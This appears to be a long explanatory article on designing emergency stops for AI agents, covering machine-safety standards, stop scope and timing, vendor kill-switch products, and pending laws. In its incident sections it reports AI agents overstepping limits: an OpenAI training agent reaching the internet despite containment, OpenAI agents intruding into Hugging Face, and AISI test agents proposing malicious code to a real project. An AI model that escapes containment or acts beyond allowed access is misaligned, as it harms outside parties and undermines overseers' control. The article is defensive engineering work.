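# Emergency stop controls for AI agents: designing status indicators and one-click, bulk and scripted halts that operators can reach in seconds

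## What an emergency stop for an AI agent is

An emergency stop for an AI agent is a control that lets a person end the agent's activity immediately, to prevent or limit harm. Product makers often call it a kill switch. It is modeled on the red button on a factory machine, and much, but not all, of what engineers know about those buttons applies to software.

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems. It lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risk. Similar language has begun to appear in law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the EU AI Act's requirement that people be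 able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

### An agent that sends duplicates

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customer email. Each new message opens a ticket, and each open ticket starts a run, which is one complete execution of the agent on one task. During the run, the model reads the message, looks up the order, writes a reply, sends it and marks the ticket as answered. Looking up, sending and marking are tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that ordinary software carries out. Then the ticket system starts rejecting the call that marks a ticket as answered. Replies still go out, but the tickets stay open, and every open ticket starts another run, which sends the customer another reply.

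Suppose an AI agent is sending customers a fifth copy of the same apology. The model isn't faulty, but that hardly matters for stopping it. The support manager turns to the control plane, the part of the system that starts, configures and stops agents. The agent's runs are on other computers, and the emails go out through a separate mail provider.

Suppose the first duplicate goes out at 9:00. The manager decides to stop the agent at 9:25, finds the right control and completes the command at 9:31, and the last duplicate goes out at 9:32. The stop time, from the first harmful action to the last, is 32 minutes. Six of those minutes are reach time, from the decision to stop to the completed command. The final minute is due to in-flight actions, which the agent had already sent to another system when the manager completed the command. At 9:31 the manager has only a requested stop. It becomes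 a confirmed stop once a person or monitoring software observes that the sending has stopped.

### Controls that look like an emergency stop

Agent platforms offer several controls that an operator in a hurry could take for an emergency stop. They differ in what goes on afterwards.

| Control | What it does | What continues on the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a task | Ends one run | All the other runs. The ticket of the cancelled run is still open, so a new run starts on it |
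| Pausing | Halts runs and keeps their state, so that they can continue from where they were | New runs, if the pause covers only existing ones. When the pause ends, each halted run sends the reply it was about to send |
| Redirecting | Gives a working agent a new instruction, such as "check for an earlier reply first" | Everything, duplicates included, until the model reads the instruction and follows it |
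| Disabling future launches | Switches off the trigger or schedule that starts runs | Runs already under way, each of which may still send a reply |
| Revoking credentials | Withdraws the keys with which the agent reaches the mail account | The runs themselves, which retry their failed sends and can still use other tools, for example one that issues refunds |
| Circuit breaker | Stops the agent automatically when it passes a limit, say three emails to one address in an hour | Everything below the limit, so each customer may still get three copies |
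| Emergency stop | Ends every run it covers and blocks new ones until a person resets it | Delivery of emails that the mail provider already holds. New customer messages pile up unanswered |

An emergency stop has to cancel the agent's current runs and disable the trigger that starts new ones, in a single action. An operator who does these steps by hand can easily do them in the wrong order. If they cancel forty runs first, the trigger may start forty more while they are still looking for the switch to disable it.

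Revoking credentials is a good backup. It takes effect at the mail provider, so it can work even when the command to stop the runs has failed, although an open session may stay valid until it expires. Redirecting the agent, which researchers also study as an alternative to stopping it, suits small faults but is weak in an emergency because it depends on the model whose behaviour is in question. A circuit breaker can act faster than any person, but only on a limit that someone thought to set beforehand.

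An emergency stop can be a button, a bulk halt or a scripted halt. A bulk halt is one command that stops many agents or runs, which the operator selects by list, filter or label. A scripted halt comes from a command-line program or an API call (a request from one program to another), so people can prepare, test and automate it. In every case, the reset, which permits a stopped agent to start again, is separate from the stop.

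### What machine safety asks of a stop

Two international standards set out how emergency stops work on machines. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop function, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, including the categories of stop. The current edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The function must be available and working at all times. It must override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once triggered, the stop holds until a person resets it by hand, and until then no start command has any effect on what it stopped. The rule that software designers most often need is that "[t]he reset shall not initiate machine start up."

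The European Commission's 2024 guide to the Machinery Directive explains why stopping takes priority over starting with the example of a machine that has several workstations, where one operator's start command must not cancel another's stop. On the email agent, the competing start command comes from software. The trigger tries to launch a run for every open ticket, so the shop has no emergency stop if the trigger can override a stop command.

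The separate reset guards against an accidental restart. Releasing the button makes the ordinary start control work again, but someone still has to use it. For the shop, a reset would allow the agent to run. It would not restart forty runs on forty open tickets, which a "resume all" button might well do. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), since replaced by the current edition, allowed people to reset a stop only where it had been triggered. For stops that work by pulling a rope, users also had to inspect the machinery along the whole rope before the reset, to find out why someone had pulled it.

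Two further clauses deserve more attention than they usually get. The first says that an emergency stop must complement other safeguards and not replace them. A check for earlier replies before each send would have protected the shop's customers better than any button. The second asks for a design that lets a person decide to press the button without considering the effects. The designer therefore has to deal in advance with any damage a sudden stop could do, which is difficult for a machine and more difficult for an agent.

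The standard makes an exception where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Commission adds that in such cases the normal stop control must be easy to identify, see and reach, even for people who do not know the machine. A simple assistant that never has more than one run open could arguably do without a separate emergency stop if its cancel button works immediately and meets the same requirements.

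### Stop categories and their software equivalents

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. JVL's motor manual, *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, gives the three definitions from an earlier European edition of the standard. The last column of the table below gives the nearest software equivalent.

| Category | On the machine | Permitted as an emergency stop? | On an agent |
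|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and the stop is uncontrolled | Yes | Killing the process |
| 1 | Power stays on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then goes off | Yes | Finishing or abandoning the current step safely, then ending the process |
| 2 | Controlled stop, and power stays on afterwards | No | Pausing |

The sources agree on the permitted categories. ISO stated in its 2006 edition that an emergency stop is category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. JVL reports the same rule from IEC 60204-1. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a sensor maker's summary that refers to the 2019 German edition, lists category 2 as a control function separate from the emergency stop. Lenze's *Stop categories*, from a drive maker, states explicitly that category 2 must not be used for switching off in an emergency.

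Industrial robots use both kinds of stop. On Universal Robots arms, the red button triggers a category 1 stop, after which the drives lose power. A light curtain, which detects a person stepping into the work area, triggers a category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, and the robot may resume on its own. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, says that keeping the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the hardware. However, the robot then depends on its control system to stay still. The European Commission warns that a failure in that system could set the machine moving, so it requires monitoring for as long as the stop lasts.

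Killing a process resembles a category 0 stop. The operating system ends the program at whatever point it has reached, without letting it clean up. This can be a poor choice for the email agent. Even once the ticket system is working again, a kill between sending an email and updating its ticket leaves the ticket open, so the agent sends another duplicate the next time it starts.

A controlled stop, modelled on category 1, takes slightly longer. The software around the model refuses any new tool call, waits for the current call to return (or abandons it where that is safe), and records which customers have had a reply. Then it ends the process and withdraws the credentials. Some calls never return, so the stop needs a short deadline after which the system kills the process regardless. It also needs ordinary code to run the sequence, because a model told to wind up its own work may take several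 more steps and could send something at any of them.

Under the machine rule, a pause would not count as an emergency stop, and that seems mostly right. Paused runs keep their state and usually their credentials, so a mistaken click or an expired timer can restart them. But the rule fits software less well than motors. A motor may need power to hold a load in position, whereas a run's state can stay in a file after the run has ended, so the shop can keep the evidence of what went wrong with nothing left running. The important thing in an emergency is that the process has ended and nothing can restart it without a reset.

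### Where the comparison breaks down

Leuze points out that shutting off a machine's energy does not guarantee that a dangerous movement stops. An unbraked vertical axis, for example, can still drop after the compressed air is safely shut off. The problem is worse for an AI agent, because the actions it starts continue in systems outside it. Its emails sit in the mail provider's queue, and its refunds sit with the payment company. Cutting the agent's power does not recall them, so an engineer who wants the stop to reach them has to build that separately, for instance with a command that empties the outgoing queue.

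A half-finished job is the software version of the falling axis. If a stop comes after the agent has cancelled a customer's order but before it has issued the refund, the stop creates a new problem. Such problems make it hard to meet ISO's rule that an operator should not have to consider the effects of a stop. A designer can meet the rule for the email agent by working out a safe way to end the use of each of its few tools. But nobody can list in advance the half-finished states of an agent that can write and run its own programs, so an operator will hesitate, with some reason, and take longer to stop it.

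Unlike a machine, which stands in one place and usually has a supply that someone can disconnect, an agent may have no single off switch. The shop's agent may run as forty copies in two regions, under a supervising program that restarts any copy that fails. If an operator kills a copy, the program may treat this as a failure and start a replacement. Perez makes the same point at the level of institutions, where many actors divide control of an agentic system and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

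In machine safety, the span of control is the machinery that one emergency stop covers. Under ISO's rules, each stop covers the whole machine by default, but the span can be smaller where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. People must then be able to tell what each button covers. The European Commission adds that a stop must also reach related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. For agents, the corresponding term is scope, the set of things one stop affects. The scope can be a single request or run, or a workflow, which is a defined sequence of steps, often with several agents, that a trigger or schedule starts. It can also be one agent with all its runs, or a workspace (some vendors say tenant), which is one organisation's or team's area on a platform with its agents, users and permissions. The widest scopes are a region,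 which is a geographic group of data centres running a copy of the service, and everything at once. An operator at a screen can't look around to see what a stop covers, as a factory worker mostly can, and knows only what the screen shows.

It is also harder to tell whether an agent has stopped. An operator can see a saw blade stop turning, but the email agent's control plane may show "stopped" as soon as it has sent the order. The Machinery Directive requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals, whereas an agent in a data centre commonly keeps running when the operator's laptop goes to sleep, which people value. A designer can apply the machine rule to agents by having each run check at intervals that it still has permission to continue, and end if it gets no answer. This also halts useful work whenever the network fails.

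Even the simplest stop can fail because nobody uses it. Perez describes a man who fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The danger was visible, and nobody needed permission to press the button. AI agents more often lack a way to be stopped. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in about 80%. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. These proportions are rough because language models did the coding and some of it required judging what could have happened.

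## How fast a stop must be

The riders at the Massachusetts station had the stop button beside them for more than twenty minutes, so moving it closer would hardly have helped. Operators of AI agents can lose time in the same way. Pressing the button often accounts for very little of the delay, so it helps to know where the time goes before setting a number for how fast a stop must be.

### The parts of stop time

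Stop time has six parts, and different people can shorten each of them.

| Part | Ends when | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software or a person registers that something is wrong | Monitoring that watches the agent as it works |
| Noticing | Someone responsible has seen the alert | Paging, and a person on call |
| Deciding | That person decides to stop the agent | Triggers agreed beforehand, and clear authority |
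| Reaching the control | The stop command is complete | The interface |
| Propagation | Every copy of the agent has received the command and starts nothing new | The engineering of the control plane |
| Completion of in-flight actions | The last action already sent has taken effect or failed | Short timeouts, and queues that an operator can empty |

In the email example, detecting, noticing and deciding took a total of 25 minutes, reaching the control took six, and in-flight actions took one. Propagation was too quick to show up in these timings. The parts don't always happen in order. An operator may decide to stop an agent, then have to return to deciding because they can't tell what the button will stop.

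A stop command takes longer to propagate through a larger system. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres around the world to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of those data centres. A stop command for a shop's support agent running in two regions may need only a few seconds to reach both, but the shop won't know until someone has measured it.

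### Harm as a rate multiplied by time

As a first estimate, the harm an agent does is its rate of harmful actions multiplied by the stop time:

harmful actions ≈ harmful actions per second × stop time in seconds

Suppose the shop has another agent that updates prices in its online catalogue, and it starts writing two wrong prices a second. The table shows four versions of this incident, with invented times in seconds.

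| | Control hard to find | Control within reach | Control within reach, trigger agreed | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Noticing | 90 | 90 | 90 | – |
| Deciding | 120 | 120 | 10 | – |
| Reaching the control | 60 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Propagation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In-flight actions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Stop time** | **340** | **285** | **175** | **20** |
| **Wrong prices** | **680** | **570** | **350** | **40** |

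The agent sets two wrong prices a second, so a control that spares the operator a 55-second search prevents 110 of them. Agreeing beforehand on what justifies a stop prevents another 220, and a circuit breaker, which needs no person, prevents more than either. Forty copies of the agent set eighty wrong prices a second, or 4,400 during the same search.

The formula is rough. It slightly overstates the last few seconds, because a stopped agent sends nothing new while its in-flight actions finish. It also counts actions regardless of what each one does. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database has done all its harm in one action. An agent mispricing a catalogue of 500 products has set every price wrong after about four minutes. Other harm speeds up. Customers who find a television at a tenth of its price tell their friends, so orders arrive faster every minute. Orders also keep arriving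 after the agent has stopped, until someone corrects the prices.

### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

In a recent incident at OpenAI, the parts of stop time differed greatly in length. During a training run, an agent in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot and asked it for help with a research question. A training run is a long process in which a model works through many tasks and learns from the results, so it includes many agent runs. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber gives four clock times from OpenAI's report on the incident.

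| Time | Event | Minutes since the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets its first reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | Monitoring software raises an alert at the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the training run by hand | 164 |

Detection took 12 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, which is quick for a Sunday. The remaining 149 minutes, or 91% of the total, came after that acknowledgement. Other accounts agree with these times, allowing for rounding. Stan counts about two and a half hours from the alert, while Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* counts them from the acknowledgement.

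According to Business Standard, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, and this led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. When an automatic stop doesn't trigger, people who know it exists may think the problem isn't serious enough to need a stop, or may wait for it to trigger. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) has a headline saying that the "kill switch failed", but only the automatic stop failed, and the manual stop worked once somebody used it.

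The published times don't show how the 149 minutes divide between deciding, reaching the control and propagation, but deciding probably took most of them. Staff at a company that runs its own training systems are unlikely to have spent two hours looking for the command, and they had a reason to hesitate, because stopping a training run over one agent interrupts all the other work in it.

The true stop time may also have been shorter than 164 minutes. The agent asked the chatbot 18 more questions and eventually told its user that it could not reliably answer the research question, so it may have finished well before 12:34. Over the whole period, it averaged about one question every nine minutes. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and at that rate a slow stop was tolerable. An agent taking two harmful actions a second would have taken 17,880 in the 149 minutes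 after the acknowledgement.

The 12-minute detection time may make the monitoring look better than it was. OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. The monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Any average detection time also leaves out the cases that nobody detected. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. Mediafax reports that the company has also revised its procedures for intervening, and DonanımHaber adds that the company has begun to test the chain of alerts.

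### A faster stop after a slower detection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop its own agents in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times on several models, with internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The test team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

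From alert to stop, OpenAI took 152 minutes and AISI was at least two and a half times as fast. But the harmful behaviour at AISI had begun on 25 July. The institute admits that it found the traffic only later, through general security monitoring, because it was not monitoring the test as it ran. Measured from the first harmful action, AISI's stop took up to three days, and nearly all of that time passed before AISI detected the traffic.

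The decision was also easier at AISI because its reviewers saw an attack on strangers, whereas OpenAI's reviewer saw an agent asking a chatbot questions. Abandoning a test also probably wastes less than abandoning a training run. OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, also says that AISI contained the activity within about an hour, but it presumably got the figure from AISI.

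Ending the runs did not undo what they had left behind. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove the agent's traces and notify the users it had dealt with. A stop command can't do this cleanup, which starts only after the agent has stopped.

### A deadline for deciding

OpenAI already had a rule against long hesitation before the September incident. It published the rule on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts "are expected to pause the relevant activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive.

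CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes and that unresolved issues pause the work automatically. In OpenAI's own wording, however, the 30 minutes start when the page goes out, and a person has to pause the work. An operator relying on CyberScoop's version could do nothing and expect the work to stop.

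The 30-minute rule is useful because it makes stopping the default, so a responder needs a good reason to let the work continue. Without that default, an unclear alert doesn't give them enough reason to stop it. CyberScoop reports that in an earlier incident at OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged the July agents' activity on 27 June, but the run was allowed to continue, and OpenAI took the affected internal service offline only after it failed on 4 July.

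On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced a deadline for its most severe alerts, a highest-priority alert went unresolved for two and a half hours. A half-hour deadline would have expired at 10:32, and staff stopped the run 122 minutes later. The published accounts don't say whether the rule covered this training run or whether anyone invoked it. A deadline probably needs a timer on the responder's screen and a named person who must act when it runs out.

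Half an hour is also a long time for a fast agent like the price agent, which would write 3,600 wrong prices in that time. OpenAI seems to regard the rule as temporary, since it describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal.

### The argument for seconds

People who design stop controls often want an operator to be able to complete a stop within seconds of deciding on it. The argument goes roughly like this:

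1. Agents act faster than people.
2. The harm they do grows with time.
3. Reach time is the part of stop time that a designer controls.
4. So the designer should get reach time down to seconds.

Many agents working together act faster than people, but a single agent doesn't always. OpenAI wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and its July incident involved large numbers of agents that shared their discoveries. The agent of 20 September asked its questions more slowly than a person could have. A designer who sells a stop control to other companies can't know whether it will have to stop fast agents or slow ones.

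Harm usually grows with time. The exceptions already described, the single disastrous action and the catalogue that runs out, don't justify building a slower control.

The designer of the monitoring system controls detection time, and AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's limits as they happen. Managers control much of the decision time, and engineers control propagation time. The interface designer controls almost all of the time it takes an operator to reach the stop control, and reducing it takes little work. The interface designer also has some influence on decision time, because people hesitate less over a control when they can see what it will stop.

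None of this yields a particular number of seconds. To get one, a team has to say how many more harmful actions it could bear after deciding to stop. Dividing that by the agent's rate gives the time available for everything after the decision, and subtracting propagation and in-flight actions leaves the reach time:

longest acceptable reach time = (tolerable further actions ÷ actions per second) − propagation − in-flight time

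If an agent sets two wrong prices a second and the shop can tolerate 40 more, the agent must stop within 20 seconds. The stop command takes ten seconds to propagate and let in-flight actions finish, so the operator has ten seconds to find and use the control. That is feasible if the control is on the screen they already have open, but unlikely if they must first log in somewhere else. If an email agent sends one duplicate a minute and the shop can tolerate five more, the operator can take several minutes to reach the control.

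With forty copies of the price agent, the shop has half a second for everything after the decision to stop. Propagation alone takes longer than that, so no stop button can be fast enough. The shop would have to run fewer copies, limit how fast they may change prices, or rely on a circuit breaker.

Stopping within seconds is a sensible default for a control that has to serve agents of unknown speed. Some agents can do harm too quickly for that limit to be safe, and slow agents could be given longer.

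### If people take hours to decide

The September incident seems to weaken the case for controls that operators can reach in seconds. Suppose reaching the control took five of OpenAI's 149 minutes. Cutting that to five seconds would have reduced the total by about 3%. A company with that problem should spend its money on something other than making the control quicker to reach.

This is right about where to start. But operators can shorten the time they take to decide, and the time to reach the control then matters more. In the price example, if the shop agrees on a trigger but leaves the control where it was, stop time falls from 340 seconds to 230, and reaching the control takes more than a quarter of that.

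An operator can decide faster if the team has agreed in advance on what should trigger a stop. If the rule is "Stop the agent if it seems to be malfunctioning", the operator has to weigh the damage against the disruption a false alarm would cause, and may also wonder whether their manager will approve. If it is "Stop the agent if more than twenty prices fall by over half within a minute", they only have to check the figures. An agreed trigger also protects the operator afterwards, since nobody can fairly blame them for following it. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. The rule on who can stop a run matters because an operator who is unsure of their authority will ask someone first.

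Operators sometimes hesitate because a stop may destroy a day's work or have effects that nobody can predict. If a stop ends runs safely and keeps their records, a mistaken stop does less harm, so operators will probably decide sooner. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI are not evidence for or against this, because neither account covers what harm the staff expected a stop to do.

An automatic stop removes the hesitation, within the limits someone set for it. It also needs a person as backup, as the events of 20 September showed. That person should have a rule for when the automatic stop should have acted but hasn't. The simplest rule is to stop the agent by hand at once and find out later why the automatic stop failed.

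### If the harm comes before anyone can act

Even if a person took only ten seconds to see an alert, understand it and press a button, which is optimistic, the price agent would have written twenty wrong prices. An agent that deletes a database or publishes a secret may have finished before the alert appears, whereas AISI's agents had up to three days.

An emergency stop is the wrong tool for harm of this kind, however fast it is. The team has to prevent the action by withholding the permission, requiring a person's approval first, or delaying the action. A delay is especially useful because it works together with the stop. Suppose the shop holds every price change for two minutes before it goes live, and a stop cancels the changes still waiting. In the version with a control within reach and an agreed trigger, stop time was 175 seconds. Customers would then see only the changes from the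 first 55 seconds or so, about 110 wrong prices instead of 350. With a three-minute hold, they would see none. The drawback is that prices are always slightly out of date, which is tolerable for televisions but probably not for airline tickets.

Even with prevention, operators still need a way to stop an agent. An agent that has deleted one database may go on to delete the next, and one that has found a way around one limit may try to get around others. Stopping the agent can't undo the harm already done, but any further harm grows with the time the operator takes.

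### Whether any rule sets a number

Several laws, bills and official frameworks call for a way to stop AI systems. Judging by their wording and published accounts, none of those below sets a limit in seconds or minutes on how long a stop may take.

| Rule | Status in late September 2026 | What it asks about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | In force, but the duty does not apply yet | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state |
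| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Voluntary US guidance | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for deactivating systems that depart from their intended use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Companies must carry out a government order "as soon as practicable" |
| AI Emergency Button Act | US Senate bill, blocked in September | Companies keep control of the switch |
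| California executive order | Signed on 18 September | State officials must advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works |

The EU provision that Perez cites covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, so it probably would not cover the shop's email agent. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

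The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's accompanying press release of 23 July, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would cover systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths. The company would have to carry out the order itself and confirm that it had done so.

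The bill's only fixed unit of time is the day, which it uses to set penalties. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, rising to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He is probably right, since officials would have to determine that an incident had occurred, consult other departments and write an order. These steps would add to the time the company takes to stop the system, so the bill makes most sense as a remedy for a company that can't or won't do so itself.

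The AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator John Kennedy proposed, would avoid that delay by leaving the switch with the companies. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill when Kennedy introduced it. California's order asks for regular checks that the switch works, which the federal bills are not reported to require. Such checks might have caught a failure like that of OpenAI's automatic stop. Financial regulators' rules on kill functions for automated trading are relevant mainly to bulk halts.

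Thierer also warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the requirement and do no more. A legal time limit would carry that risk, especially if it measured the wrong interval. On 20 September OpenAI acknowledged its alert in three minutes, which would satisfy almost any limit on acknowledgement. A limit on the time from the alert to the end of the run would have caught the problem at OpenAI, but AISI could have met a one-hour limit of this kind after three days of harmful activity. A rule that covered both cases would have to count from the first harmful action, which investigators often can't date until well after the agent has stopped.

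## What a stop applies to: run, workflow, agent, workspace or region

A stop ends only the work within its scope, however quickly an operator completes it. If the support manager cancels one of the email agent's forty runs in two seconds, customers still get duplicate emails from the other thirty-nine. Shutting down the shop's whole workspace would end the duplicates, but it would also stop order confirmations and fraud checks.

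Suppose the shop has thirteen agents in its workspace, on a platform that serves many companies from two regions. The email agent is also part of a returns workflow, in which it writes to the customer, a second agent checks the returned parcel and a third issues the refund. A stop could have any of seven scopes.

| Scope | What stops | What continues | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One call to a model or a tool | The run, which may try the same call again | Usually nobody |
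| Run | All further steps on one ticket | The agent's other runs, and the trigger, which may start a new run on the same ticket | The customer who wrote in |
| Workflow | Every step of the returns process, including the other two agents' steps | The same three agents' work outside returns | Everyone waiting for a refund |
| Agent | All the email agent's runs, and any new ones | The other twelve agents, some of which may be waiting for its answers | Every workflow that uses the agent |
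| Workspace | All thirteen agents and their triggers | Other companies' agents | All the shop's staff and customers |
| Region | Every run in one group of data centres, whichever company it belongs to | Copies of the same agents in the other region | Other companies with runs there |
| Everything | Every run on the platform | In-flight actions in outside systems | All the platform's customers |

These scopes don't all fit inside one another. Stopping the returns workflow leaves the email agent answering ordinary messages, and a workspace may have runs in both regions. Only the company that operates the platform can stop a region. The faulty agent may then reappear in another region, because platforms often move work when a region stops responding. For a regional stop to hold, the operator also has to switch off that transfer.

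### Stopping a single run

Many vendors offer a way to stop a session, which is one conversation or continuous stretch of work with an agent and can include several runs. Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a call that programs can use to terminate one session of an agent that Microsoft hosts. Veeva's *Cancel Agent Action Execution* describes a narrower call, which applies to one agent action in progress. This call only requests a cancellation, so the action may finish first.

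A similar delay affects the stop button in the chat window of an agent platform from T-Systems, a German IT company. Text stops appearing on the user's screen immediately, but T-Systems says the agent checks for the cancellation only between steps, so a long tool call may well run to its end. Administrators get a "Force Stop" button for each execution and a "Stop All" button for all executions under way. T-Systems describes both as acting on executions already running, so an operator should check whether new ones can start before relying on either button.

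Cloudera, a data platform company, offers a stop for workflows. According to its *Stopping a workflow*, the stop immediately terminates the active agents, saves their progress and releases the computers they were using.

Some controls look like a stop for one run but aren't. On Anthropic's platform, archiving a session keeps new events from reaching it, but Anthropic notes that an operator must interrupt a running session before archiving it. The support-software company LiveAgent has no control in its panel for canceling a run once it has begun, according to its page *Can I stop or cancel an AI agent run*. A run that pauses because the model provider is limiting traffic also resumes on its own. To halt even a single bad run there, an operator needs a stop that covers more than that run.

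### MuleSoft's four scopes

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, said when it announced the general release of its Agent Kill Switch that an operator could stop a single request, a session, an agent instance or an entire tenant. It also said that on most platforms the only option is to take down the whole system the agents run on. That seems exaggerated, because Microsoft, Cloudera and others document narrower stops.

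The technical documentation covers much less than the announcements. The product works at model proxies, gateways that pass an agent's requests to an AI model.

| Level | What MuleSoft claims | What *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* documents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Halts one call that went wrong | No procedure |
| Session | Halts one conversation | No procedure |
| Agent instance | Blocks the agent at every model proxy, cuts it off from other agents, revokes its tokens and blocks its credentials | Blocks the agent's identity at each model proxy where an administrator has applied the kill switch policy |
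| Tenant | Halts the whole organisation's agents | No procedure |

The other three levels may still work, even though the procedures for them are missing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also lists all four levels, but it relays the company's description of its product and reports no test. Buyers should ask the company to demonstrate each level.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* says an administrator has to apply the agent-level blocking policy to each model proxy beforehand, and that the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, although MuleSoft advertises a block on every proxy simultaneously. If the shop has five proxies and someone forgot to apply the policy to one, the email agent may still reach a model through it.

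The documented way to stop an agent starts from a list of agents that the detection software has flagged. The operator opens the agent's history, selects "Quarantine agent" and confirms. If the agent hasn't been flagged, the operator would probably have to type its identifier into the policy on every proxy, and the identifier must match exactly.

Cutting an agent off from its model prevents it from choosing new actions, but doesn't necessarily stop an action the model has already chosen or a program the agent wrote and started earlier. Revoking the agent's credentials would do more to stop these. MuleSoft claimed in a preview that the kill switch revokes tokens instantly, but the documented quarantine blocks access to models and has no step for revoking credentials such as the email agent's key to the mail provider.

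MuleSoft's *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* also advertises a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts traffic at once. The documented quarantine does not offer this choice. MuleSoft says a "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact earlier state, and argues that a mistaken stop would therefore do little harm. The documented command restores the agent's access to models. Neither version of the command could take back an email, and a restored agent might act on outdated information.

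### Future and current runs at ServiceNow

ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' support tickets and other office work, has separate controls for future and current runs, which it calls "executions". An administrator can switch off an agent or make its trigger inactive, and either should prevent new runs. To stop a current run, a user can open the menu on the workflow's card, which appears on the record the workflow is working on, and select "Cancel" (ServiceNow, *In-product experience for agentic workflows*, 2025).

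Users have found other executions harder to end. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, a thread on ServiceNow's forum, SN Arch Guy (2025) asked how to cancel executions that the administrators' screen listed as in progress. One reply suggested cancelling the underlying transaction, but there was none to cancel. A more knowledgeable reply recommended an "End flow" button on the testing screen, or a script that ends the agent's conversation. The user upgraded the software and still couldn't find the button. By February 2026 it had appeared, but it disappeared when the agent was waiting for more information, so the user could not cancel the test.

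Preventing new executions can also fail. Balakrishna_ABK, in *How to deactivate AI Agent*, switched an agent off, saved the change and found it still active. One reply attributed this to a screen that doesn't always update the underlying records. The advice was to withdraw the agent's version record and then switch off its trigger separately. Two forum threads are too few to show how common such problems are, and later releases may have fixed them. Even so, operators need to know about such steps before an agent misbehaves.

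ServiceNow also has a feature it calls a kill switch, but this one is a scheduled job that looks once a day for triggers that keep firing on the same records. By default, it counts a trigger as runaway if it has fired five times on each of at least 25 records within 24 hours. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes three modes. The default mode only sends warning emails. In "enforce" mode, the job deactivates the trigger on the third consecutive day.

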